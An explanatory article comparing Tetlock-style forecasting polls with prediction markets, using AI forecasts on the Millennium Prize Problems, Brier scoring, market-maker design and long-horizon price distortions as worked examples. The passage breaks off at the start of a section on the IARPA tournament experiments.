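# Tetlock-style forecasting applied to artificial intelligence, and how it differs from prediction markets

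## Tetlock's method, prediction markets, and what "forecast anything" means

Tetlock-style forecasting uses human judgment to estimate the probabilities of future events. Organisers write questions precise enough that anyone can later tell what the answer was, ask people for a probability on each, score the forecasts against what happened, and give more weight to people who have scored well. It is named after Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who began testing political experts this way in the 1980s. Researchers call it a prediction poll when they combine the forecasts statistically into one probability, and a forecasting tournament when the forecasters also compete for rank. In a prediction market, people instead buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability.

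Enthusiasts often say that Tetlock's approach has unlimited reach, while markets are limited to what people will bet on. Whether that contrast holds depends a lot on what "unlimited" means. A single question about AI, which forecasters have addressed with both methods, illustrates most of the difficulties.

### A panel and a market on the same prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 it had recognised one solution, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the remaining problems by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers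 of 10%, 20% and 60% from 277 experts. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave a probability of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Traders had a contract on nearly the same thing. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists the contract's terms and its prices from some time before the AI proofs of autumn 2026. The prices were 13% for an award before 2028, 38% before 2030, and 58% before 2035. If such a contract pays $1 and costs 38 cents, a trader who thinks the true chance is 50% expects to make 12 cents by buying it. If enough traders agree and buy, the price will rise without anyone having to state a probability.

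The market's 38% is higher than the panel's 20%, but traders may not have been more bullish about AI, because the two forecasts are for different events. The contract pays out whether a human or a machine solves the problem, which makes its event more likely than the panel's. Other terms make its event less likely: it requires a positive proof (a disproof normally does not count) and an official announcement before 1 January 2030, while the panel's date runs to the end of 2030. Most comparisons between polls and markets involve some mismatch like this.

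### Wording, resolution and base rates

A forecasting question is a question about the future, worded so that anyone can tell the answer by a set date. Resolution means deciding that answer by rules fixed in advance. These rules can matter more than the subject. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster who also works on LEAP, explains his answers to the Forecasting Research Institute. One of them concerns whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Under LEAP's rules, the Clay Institute must accept the solution, and five specialists must agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI." The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication and looks for general acceptance among mathematicians, so a prize by the end of 2027 needed a published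 solution by the end of 2025. Mayland gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The experts' median forecast for 2027 was five times Mayland's. Some experts perhaps expected the Institute to move faster, but it seems more likely that many were answering a looser question, whether AI would solve one of these problems by then. LEAP found that mainly forecasters with low estimates mentioned the two-year rule.

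The two readings have since diverged. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, found together with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed by computer the next day that every step was valid. In any ordinary sense AI has now done what LEAP asked about, but the question is still open. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the prize process as "deliberately unhurried", and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December after the Riemann proof, defended that pace. Mayland's 2% forecast will very probably earn an excellent score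 when 2027 ends, a year after the mathematics was done. A little doubt remains because, under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), only the Institute may modify or interpret the rules.

Other questions on the same subject used different criteria. A play-money market, which Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* reproduces, accepts a peer-reviewed paper in a recognised journal, so it could resolve well before any prize is awarded. A contract on the exchange Polymarket, preserved in Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025?*, would have paid out if the Institute announced an award "or otherwise" if one of the problems had been solved, wording that leaves much to the judgment of whoever resolves the contract.

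The same trouble arises outside mathematics. Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, both offered contracts on who would perform at Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B appeared on stage, danced and mouthed lyrics, but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. According to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, Polymarket ruled that this was a performance, while Kalshi read its terms more conservatively. Trading on the Kalshi market alone had exceeded $47 million.

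Once the wording is clear, forecasters in Tetlock's tradition usually look for a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. For the prize problems, the obvious base rate is one solution among seven problems in 25 years. At a constant rate of one solution per 175 problem-years, the six remaining problems have about a 16% chance of yielding at least one solution in five years. Mayland objected that the problems predate 2000 and are on average about a century old. That gives one solution per 700 problem-years and a chance of about 4%. Both base rates are defensible, and the choice between them changes the answer fourfold even before the forecaster considers AI. Most of the skill lies in deciding how far to adjust from the base rate. Mayland went well above both figures, chiefly because Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had suggested in early 2025 that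 a solution might be a year and a half away.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong after a single event, so scorers measure how far it lay from what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write p for the forecast probability and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The simple version is (p − o)², which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. For a 70% forecast it works out like this:

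- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, including "no". The 70% forecaster implicitly gives "no" a 30% probability, which is off by the same amount. The scores therefore double, to 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not, on a scale from 0 to 2. Papers from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's best-known research programme, use this scale. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, uses 0 to 1. A reader who misses the difference will think one group of forecasters is twice as bad as another when they are equally good.

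| Forecast | Event happens (0–1 scale) | Event does not happen (0–1 scale) | Event happens (0–2 scale) | Event does not happen (0–2 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Lower scores are better. The penalty grows steeply as a wrong forecast becomes more confident, which is part of why forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe.

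ForecastBench also publishes an index on which higher is better. The index is easily mistaken for a percentage of correct answers. In effect, it takes the square root of the average Brier score (0-to-1 scale), subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that an infallible forecaster scores 100, one who answers 50% to everything scores 50, and one who gives 70% to every event that happens and 30% to every event that does not scores 70.

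An average Brier score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. About 70% of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Suppose 40 out of 100 possible events happen. Ann gives every event a 40% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and her average score on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.24. Ben gives fifty events a 70% chance, and 35 of them happen. He gives the other fifty a 10% chance, and 5 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but because he has separated the likelier events from the rest, his average is 0.15. Carla sorts the events exactly as Ben does but is overconfident, saying 90% where he says 70%, which raises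 her average to 0.17.

The arithmetic behind these figures is general. For forecasts grouped by the probability stated:

average Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − discrimination

Here b is the share of events that happened (0.4 in the example, so the first term is 0.24). Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast given to each group of events and how often events in that group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and b. Ben and Carla both have a discrimination of 0.09, but Ben's calibration error is 0 and Carla's is 0.02. The first term depends on the questions and not on the forecaster's skill, so comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is of little use.

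### Where the method came from

Tetlock traces the work to 1984, when he had just received tenure at Berkeley and American specialists were arguing over where the Soviet Union was heading. As he told Nathan Labenz in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, liberals feared that Ronald Reagan would push Soviet leaders to take a harder line, and conservatives thought the Soviet system incapable of change. Neither camp foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but afterwards both explained them easily and felt vindicated. Tetlock concluded that the only way to find out what experts knew was to collect their forecasts before the event.

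Tetlock published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*, which drew on 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts. Most questions offered three possible futures: no change, a move in one direction, or a move in the other. As a crude baseline, Tetlock used a chimpanzee throwing darts, which gives each future a probability of one third. Many experts had trouble beating it, and more trouble beating simple rules that extended recent trends. They were also overconfident. Tetlock said in the *Fireside Chat* that when experts said they were 85% sure, they were right roughly 65% to 70% of the time. In 1988, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that the average expert would struggle to outdo an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, and Tetlock considers that prediction more or less accurate.

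The study established that reputation and fluency are poor guides to accuracy, and that forecasts have to be scored. People have drawn too much from it, and Tetlock rejects the reading that experts are useless. The finding concerned political and economic forecasts, where a specialist's knowledge of how the present situation arose may not help much in predicting what comes next.

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to improve forecasting, in which rival university teams predicted the answers to hundreds of questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers. They found in experiments that selecting forecasters, training them, putting them in teams and combining their answers by formula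 each improved accuracy. They used the term "superforecasters" for those who ranked in the top 2% of their experimental condition in a season.

The term "superforecaster" has since come to cover more people. Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of the Project, certifies new superforecasters from its own open tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute draws LEAP's roughly 60 superforecasters from both the Project's original group and those the company certified. The Institute, whose president is Tetlock, now carries on much of his programme and runs ForecastBench as well as LEAP. Its superforecasters earned their standing mostly on geopolitical questions with deadlines of months, but in LEAP they answer questions about AI in 2040. How far their record carries over to such questions has to be tested.

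### Three meanings of "forecast anything"

"Forecast anything" is shorthand for a claim people make about Tetlock's method, though the phrase does not seem to be his. The closest statement comes from the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock's co-author on the popular book *Superforecasting* (2015). Writing about AI systems in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Gardner imagines everyone on the planet getting first-rate forecasts on "almost any question imaginable" at almost no cost. *Superforecasting* advises readers to skip questions so cloudy that no method beats chance. The shorthand can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

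Forecasters can move between fields without being specialists in each. The IARPA questions covered the Syrian civil war, Greek membership of the eurozone, Russian moves in Crimea and Spanish bond yields. Gardner describes newer tournaments with questions on the Tour de France, a film's opening weekend and Chinese export bans. Tetlock recalls critics who objected that such events were unique and that nobody could put probabilities on them. He replied that people who tried anyway, and kept track of their scores, got better at it. That answer is good but limited, because a probability for a one-off event can be checked only as part of a larger set, such as a few hundred forecasts.

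One reading of "forecast anything" is that people can forecast any question that can be worded so that it resolves. Clever wording does widen the range. For example, there is no agreed test for whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level ability across the board, exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how LEAP instead asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. That question can resolve, but it is about the future opinions of a particular group, and a forecaster could be right about the technology and wrong about the panel. Every rewording of this kind makes forecasts possible to score but loses some of the original question's meaning.

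Forecasters can give a probability for any question, including one that will never resolve, such as whether the Soviet Union would have collapsed if Jimmy Carter had beaten Reagan in 1980. Tetlock uses a nearly identical example to show how much of what passes for historical fact rests on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Since no event can show whether such an answer is right, the best reason to trust it is that the forecaster does well on questions that do resolve. But those scores cannot directly show whether the skill transfers to questions that don't. The claim to forecast literally anything depends on that transfer, and this is the part of the claim with the least support.

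Even if forecasters could answer any question, someone would still have to think of the questions. Gardner imagines a person who wonders, on 1 September 2001, whether there will be major terrorist attacks in the United States within six months. The answer would have been a small and not very useful probability. The valuable part was thinking of the question, and scoring forecasts does not teach people to do that.

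### In what sense a market is narrow

Prediction markets cover a wide range of subjects. Solflare's *Physics & Math* lists contracts on nuclear fusion, quantum computers and the Fields Medal, and the exchanges also take bets on how many times Elon Musk will post in a week. However, markets are limited by their need for a contract, traders and a payout, none of which a panel requires.

Somebody must write the contract and an exchange must agree to list it, often under federal regulation in the United States. Exchanges also set their own conditions. Kalshi's terms, for instance, used to set a "position limit" on what each member could hold, which was $25,000 in one example. In a 2024 notice to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Kalshi said it was replacing such limits with "position accountability levels", which in that example meant 25,000 contracts of $1 each. The Millennium Prize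 contract bars trading by anyone with material non-public information and by employees of the organisations whose reports settle it, including the Clay Institute. As a result, some of the people best placed to judge are not allowed to trade.

A prediction market also needs people who want to trade. The listing for the Millennium Prize contract shows about $71,000 in total volume, and 228 people traded the Polymarket version. Kalshi's Super Bowl market drew several hundred times as much money. The price in a thin market may reflect the views of a handful of people on the day they happened to look. Kalshi also had a contract on P versus NP, another of the prize problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its price for a resolution before 2028 rose from about 5% to above 50% within a week of the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz, who writes about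 AI every week, had not known the contract existed and thought the old price had been too low.

The hardest limit on prediction markets is the payout. An exchange has to pay one side or the other, so it cannot handle a question that never resolves. A panel can still ask such a question and record the answers, but it cannot score them, and the score was the reason for trusting the method. On questions that do resolve, a poll's advantage is mostly convenience, because it needs no exchange and no opposing bettor. It does need people's time, so its forecasts are not available on demand. LEAP spent four weeks collecting answers to its second set of questions.

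### Forecasts about AI and forecasts by AI

Cheap AI forecasters would change that last point, but forecasts by AI can be confused with forecasts about AI. LEAP collects people's forecasts about AI, while ForecastBench collects forecasts made by AI, mostly on other subjects such as elections and wars. Here, an AI forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities on forecasting questions, usually with search tools and several runs combined. How such systems compare with the best humans is a separate question from how well anyone, human or machine, can predict the course of AI. A model could match superforecasters on inflation and elections without being especially good at predicting how AI will develop.

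The two overlap when someone asks a model about AI. Gardner asked Google's Gemini when AI would forecast better than the best humans, and the output was that AI would do so consistently by June 2027. Nobody could score this forecast as it stands, because it gives a date but doesn't specify the questions, the human opponents or the margin of victory.

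## How scores and prices reward information, and which questions each can handle

A prediction poll works only if forecasters report what they believe, and a prediction market works only if informed people trade on what they know. The incentives meant to encourage this behavior can be stated exactly, which makes it fairly easy to see where they fail.

### Why honest reports get the best Brier scores

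Suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster reports p. On the 0-to-1 scale, the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens, which has probability q, and p² if it does not, which has probability 1 − q. The expected score, meaning the average over many such events, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying this out gives q − 2pq + p². Adding and subtracting q² then gives

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

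The first part depends only on the event, and even a forecaster who knew q exactly could not avoid it. The second part is the penalty for reporting something other than q, and it is zero only when p = q. On the 0-to-2 scale both parts double. Real forecasters don't know q, but the algebra is the same if their own belief replaces it, so reporting that belief gives the best score they can expect. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

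A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a squared-error penalty of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises that to 0.25, and so does retreating to 50%. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%, and would soon learn to exaggerate. Another proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its penalty is infinite if an event forecast at 0% happens.

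Small errors barely affect the Brier score, where lower is better: being five percentage points off adds only 0.0025 on average. Luck matters far more on a single question, because a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. It therefore takes many questions to tell good forecasters from slightly worse ones. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated contests of 100 questions and found that a forecaster whose probabilities were typically 10 points off beat one who was 15 points off only about three times in four.

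Forecasters can also make their average scores look better by answering only easy questions. To counter this, the Good Judgment Project gave anyone who skipped a question the average score of the active forecasters in the same experimental condition, according to *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024). The Project also scored every forecast daily and carried the last one forward until the forecaster changed it, so forecasters scored better if they updated early and worse if they left an outdated forecast in place.

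### What a leaderboard does to honesty

The proof assumes that forecasters want the best expected score, but in a tournament many of them want to win. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and faces a single rival who will report 90%. If she reports 80%, she beats the rival only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, her expected Brier score is worse, but she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

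Some competitors do think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He explained afterwards that he had modelled what the other entrants would submit as well as the games, then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize. The Good Judgment Project also had leaderboards, with superforecaster status as the prize. The temptation remained there, but it was probably weaker than in the two-person example, because one bold answer matters less among the hundred or so questions of a typical season.

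Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition that picks its winner without using chance can always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. They propose holding a lottery for each event, in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting is then optimal if the events are unrelated, and with enough events the best forecaster almost certainly wins. However, organisers may have trouble persuading contestants to accept a prize decided partly by chance.

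Even if everyone is honest, the winner may not be the best forecaster. Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ran from zero to 30 points. The most accurate never won, and the likeliest winner was around the 100th most accurate. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many mediocre ones scored better because their errors happened to be in the direction of the outcomes. Better forecasters won more often when Aldous raised the typical errors to between 15 and 45 points. The simulation assumes that contestants err independently, which people reading the same news do not, so it is a reason to check whether last year's winners do well again, not to ignore them.

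### Trading with people and trading with a formula

A score rewards accuracy even if the forecaster repeats what everyone else thinks. A market pays only for information that the price does not yet reflect, so a trader who agrees with the price earns nothing by trading. How traders are paid depends on the market's design.

Most exchanges use an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell. To buy the Millennium Prize contract at 38 cents, a trader needs someone willing to buy "No" for 62 cents. The two stakes add up to the $1 that one of them will collect. If nobody takes the other side, there is no trade and the price carries no new information. Exchanges sometimes pay people to make offers. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* programme, for example, pays traders who leave standing offers close to the current price.

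A deeper difficulty, which the economist Robin Hanson has stressed, is that careful people may all decline to bet. Before fees, what one trader wins another loses, so a person offered a bet should wonder what the other side knows. To get round this, Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turned a scoring rule into a market. The market starts with a published probability. Anyone may replace it with a new one, and that person then receives the new probability's score and pays the score of the one it replaced. Each person therefore gains by improving on the last forecast and loses by making it worse. The payments for intermediate forecasts cancel out, so a sponsor covers only the difference between the scores of the first and last forecasts.

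With the logarithmic score, this works out as an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and will always trade. Let y and n be the numbers of Yes and No shares it has sold, and let b be a "liquidity parameter" that the sponsor chooses. For a contract that pays $100, the price is

price of Yes = $100 × e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The Good Judgment Project ran play-money markets of this type with b set at 250. Before anyone trades, y and n are both zero and the price is $50. If a trader then buys 100 Yes shares, the price rises to $100 × 1.492 ÷ 2.492, or $59.87, because e^(100/250) is about 1.492. The price rises as the trader buys, so the shares cost about $55 each on average. The total, about $5,500, is more than half of the $10,000 that each trader started with. If the event happens, the trader makes a profit of about $4,500.

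If this trader believes the true probability is 59.87%, the purchase has an expected profit of about $490. Buying 150 shares instead would push the price to $64.57 and cut the expected profit to about $370. The trader maximizes expected profit by buying until the price matches their belief, just as a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting their true belief. For the trader, this holds only if they have enough money to move the price that far and don't plan to trade again at someone else's expense.

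If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2 times the payout per share, however many people trade. Here that is 250 × 0.693 × $100, or about $17,300 in play money. With a real payout of $1 a share, the maximum loss would be $173. If there are more than two possible answers, all starting at the same price, ln 2 becomes the natural logarithm of the number of answers. With a larger b, a trade of a given size moves the price less, but the sponsor's maximum loss rises in proportion.

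A sponsor can therefore get a price for almost any resolvable question that a few people are willing to think about. In a randomised comparison, the automated design beat the order book, particularly when there were few traders. Hanson also showed that the same subsidy can cover combinations of events, including the conditional bets discussed in a later section, though calculating all the prices may be impractical. A market subsidised in this way is a lot like a poll whose organiser pays participants for improving the forecast.

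### When a price is not a probability

A price of 38 cents equals a 38% probability only under fairly special conditions. One complication is that traders have limited money. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, describe a simple case where traders don't mind risk and each stakes the same fixed budget. That budget buys fewer shares at a higher price, so supply and demand balance at 70 cents only when 70% of traders think the event is more than 70% likely. The typical trader is then more confident than the price implies. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, defend reading prices as probabilities. They find that prices are close to the traders' average belief in a broad range of models, with the gap depending on how much traders dislike risk and how widely they disagree.

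Some buyers use contracts as insurance rather than to forecast. A farmer who would be ruined by a drought might pay 12 cents for a contract that has a 10% chance of paying $1. The brokerage Interactive Brokers advertises event contracts for hedging economic and climate risks. Speculators can push the price back towards 10 cents by selling to the farmer, but only if they have money to spare and expect enough profit to bother. Page and Clemen also discuss people who trade to move a price that others will act on, and employees who can bet on a project and then affect how it turns out. The evidence on how often manipulation works is mixed.

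Fees and thin trading leave pricing errors uncorrected. If a contract costs 70 cents and the fee is 2 cents, buying is profitable on average only if the event's probability exceeds 72%. Polymarket charges no fees on geopolitical and world-events contracts. In a thinly traded market, the best offer to buy a contract might be 30 cents and the best offer to sell 44. Any probability in between is consistent with those offers, and a website that displays "37%" is showing only the midpoint.

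Very unlikely events are a problem for both methods. Prices at Interactive Brokers generally run from about 1 cent to 99 cents, so they can't distinguish a one-in-a-hundred event from a one-in-ten-thousand event. A forecaster in a poll can write 0.01%, but has little reason to choose that number carefully. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.01% worsens the average Brier score by about 0.0001, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of questions.

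### Money locked up for years

Long waits distort prices even when everyone agrees on how likely the event is. Suppose interest rates are 4% and a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1 in ten years. A dollar due in ten years is worth 1 ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or 68 cents, today, so a 50% chance of receiving it is worth 34 cents rather than 50.

If money elsewhere earns 4% a year, $1 paid in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so someone who thinks an event has a one-half chance values Yes and No at 34 cents each. But the two sides together must put up $1, so if Yes sold for 34 cents, No would cost 66 cents. People who think the chance is one half therefore will not trade at all, and dividing the price by 0.68 does not recover the probability. Page and Clemen give the general condition. If money elsewhere would grow by a factor g before the contract pays, and the price of Yes is p, then only people who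 believe the probability is above p × g will buy Yes, and only people who believe it is below 1 − (1 − p) × g will buy No. Over ten years at 4%, g is 1.48. At a price of 50 cents, everyone whose belief lies between 26% and 74% stays out, which probably includes most sensible people. At 90 cents nobody should buy Yes, even if the event is certain. As a result, prices are too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones, a pattern that also appears in trading records.

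A five-year wait can keep a trader's information out of a prediction market's price. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, imagines a trader who sees a contract at 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60. Her expected profit is 20% of her stake whether she waits a day or five years. Over five years, a bond at 4% earns about 22% with hardly any risk, so she doesn't trade and the price stays at 50 cents.

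*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives an example from Polymarket. For months in 2025, No shares in a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year traded at around 96 cents, which implies a 4% chance of his return if the price is read as a probability. A buyer of No stood to earn about 4.2% for tying up money for most of the year, roughly what a safe investment would have paid, so the price could have stayed at 96 cents even if traders had no doubt that the answer was No.

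Exchanges have two ways to reduce the distortion. One is to release some of the money early, which Polymarket can do in contests with several candidates. In a three-way race, someone who holds a No share on candidate A and another on candidate B will collect $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. That is equivalent to $1 in cash plus a Yes share in C, and Polymarket lets the holder swap the two No shares for these immediately.

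The other way is to pay interest on open positions, and several exchanges now do:

- Kalshi started in October 2024. It lists a variable rate of 3.50% a year on cash and positions alike, for US customers whose monthly balance averages at least $250.
- ForecastEx, another US exchange, pays an "incentive coupon" that works like interest. Interactive Brokers gave the rate as 3.13% in July 2026.
- Polymarket was paying 4% in March 2026, but only on 13 listed contracts, all of them about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine. The money came from Polymarket's own treasury.

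A contract that pays interest is still not as good as a bond. Maresca points out that exchanges calculate interest on the contract's current market value, so a trader whose $500 position falls to $250 earns interest on only $250. Someone who would otherwise hold shares may also want a return above 3.5%. To estimate how much interest helps, Maresca had language models trade with each other in simulated markets where the true probability was known. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years increased the error in prices by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of the increase. The language models put 17% of their wealth into the two-year market without interest and 62% with it, compared with 75% in the four-day market. An earlier theoretical model implied a bias of about 6 points, so either the problem has been exaggerated or language models trade more rationally than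 people do. Two years is also short for questions about AI or the climate.

Polls don't lock up money, because participants stake none. But forecasters still have to wait for their scores, and a score due in 2050 gives them little reason to work hard today.

### Why an extinction contract cannot pay

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100 is worthless to its buyer, whether the risk is one in a million or nine in ten. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to pay or collect the dollar, and otherwise the contract pays nothing.

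The price of a No share does not reveal how likely traders think extinction is, either. A No share pays $1 if people are still around in 2100, as does an ordinary bond of the same length, and neither is of any use if people are extinct. No should therefore trade like a bond among both optimists and pessimists. At most, fear of extinction would affect interest rates in general, since people who expect no future have less reason to save, but it would not create a gap between the prices of the contract and the bond.

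Two people who trust each other can avoid this problem with a loan. The optimist gives the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays $200 in ten years if humanity survives. At 4% interest, a certain $200 in ten years is worth $135 today, so the pessimist gains by accepting if the risk of extinction is above about 26%. An exchange could not easily offer this loan, because it would have to hold the pessimist's money as security to guarantee repayment, and the pessimist agreed only to have money to spend before any extinction. Contracts on lesser catastrophes have a milder version of this problem, to the extent that the event would disrupt payments or make money less useful.

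A poll can at least ask about extinction, but the Brier score doesn't reward honest answers, because forecasters can only receive a score if extinction did not happen. Their score is then always p², where p is the probability they gave, so an answer of 0% scores best whatever they believe. Organisers who ask about extinction have to rely on their forecasters' honesty and track record on other questions.

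### The chance of an event and the size of its consequences

Even an accurate probability doesn't show how much the event would matter. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has repeatedly raised this objection to forecasting tournaments, once with Tetlock as co-author. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish yes-or-no bets, which they call "binaries", from "vanilla" exposures, whose gains or losses depend on the size of what happens. Most real-world exposures are vanilla. Rare extreme events can dominate a vanilla exposure but barely affect a binary, which pays the same however far the outcome passes the threshold. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) complains that economists and decision researchers far too often substitute one for the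 other.

An airline that loses $1 million for every dollar by which the price of oil exceeds $100 might buy contracts that pay $10 million if oil goes above $100. At $105 it loses $5 million and collects $10 million, but at $160 it loses $60 million and still collects $10 million. Even if the contracts were priced perfectly, they would be the wrong protection, because their payout is fixed while the airline's losses grow with the oil price. This is why Taleb and Tetlock warn that hedging such "vanilla" exposures with binary bets can be disastrous.

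The obvious repair is to ask about several sizes instead of one threshold. Suppose forecasters give these chances for the death toll of an epidemic in the coming year, with a 90% chance of no epidemic:

| Deaths | Chance | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7% | 700 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.7% | 7,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 |

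Expected deaths come to 129,700, and more than three quarters of them are in the last row. If the true chance in that row is 0.2%, the total rises by 77%. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 0.2% loses one millionth of a point on the Brier scale, and the price of a contract with a 1-cent minimum can't reflect the difference. When extreme outcomes account for most of the expected harm, neither method rewards people for getting the most important probabilities right. An exchange could list a contract that pays in proportion to the toll, but it would have to cap the payout at whatever the sellers had put up, so the payout would stop rising before the toll reached the extreme.

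This limits how people can use forecasts more than it discredits them. Many decisions depend on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until an aid convoy arrives, and for those a good probability is most of what the planner needs. But the same limit makes an excellent record on binary questions weak evidence of skill at judging how large a catastrophe would be.

### Access, secrecy and reasons

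The choice between the two methods is largely practical. The Good Judgment Project required a bachelor's degree and about three hours of tests and training. It gave participants a gift certificate, worth $250 in most seasons, for making at least 25 forecasts, regardless of accuracy. Exchanges' requirements mainly concern age, residence and money. Cash App's *Disclosure* for Kalshi sets a minimum age of 18, and Interactive Brokers requires clients to be 21 to trade event contracts.

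A small group of selected forecasters can work on confidential questions with less risk of a leak, but outsiders have to trust whoever selects them and decides how to weight their answers. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, Hanson accepts that restricting entry to proven forecasters improves accuracy and might suit a private company. When a question is public and people distrust one another's motives, he would still let as many people trade as possible, because whoever controls admission could favour insiders.

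Polls are clearly better than markets for learning the reasons behind a forecast, because organisers can ask forecasters to write them down. A reader can then see, for instance, which forecasters had noticed a two-year waiting rule. A market price comes with no explanation, and traders who know something useful have a strong incentive not to share it until they have finished buying.

| | Prediction poll | Prediction market |
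|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The organiser, in fees, prizes or gift certificates; volunteers also give their time | Losing traders pay the winners; a sponsor may cover an automated market maker's losses |
| Who can join | Whoever the organiser admits, which may be a few people with good records | Adults with money who meet the exchange's rules; some contracts bar insiders |
| Time horizon | Any date, but the score arrives only at resolution | Best over weeks or months; over years, locked-up money keeps traders away unless positions earn enough interest |
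| Secrecy | The organiser can keep questions and answers private | Contracts and prices are public on an open exchange; a company can run a private market |
| Reasons given | Written reasons, if the organiser asks for them | None, and traders may profit by hiding theirs |
| Kinds of question | Anything people can put a probability on, though scores need a resolution and someone left to receive them | Events with a contract, a willing trader or market maker on the other side, and a payout the winner can use |

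## Experiments on what makes geopolitical forecasts accurate

A good scoring rule shows who forecasts well but not why. Most of the evidence on why comes from the tournament IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015.

### The tournament as an experiment

Five university-based groups worked on the same questions, about 500 over four seasons, and submitted a probability for each open question every day. Each group recruited its own forecasters and chose its own way of combining their answers.

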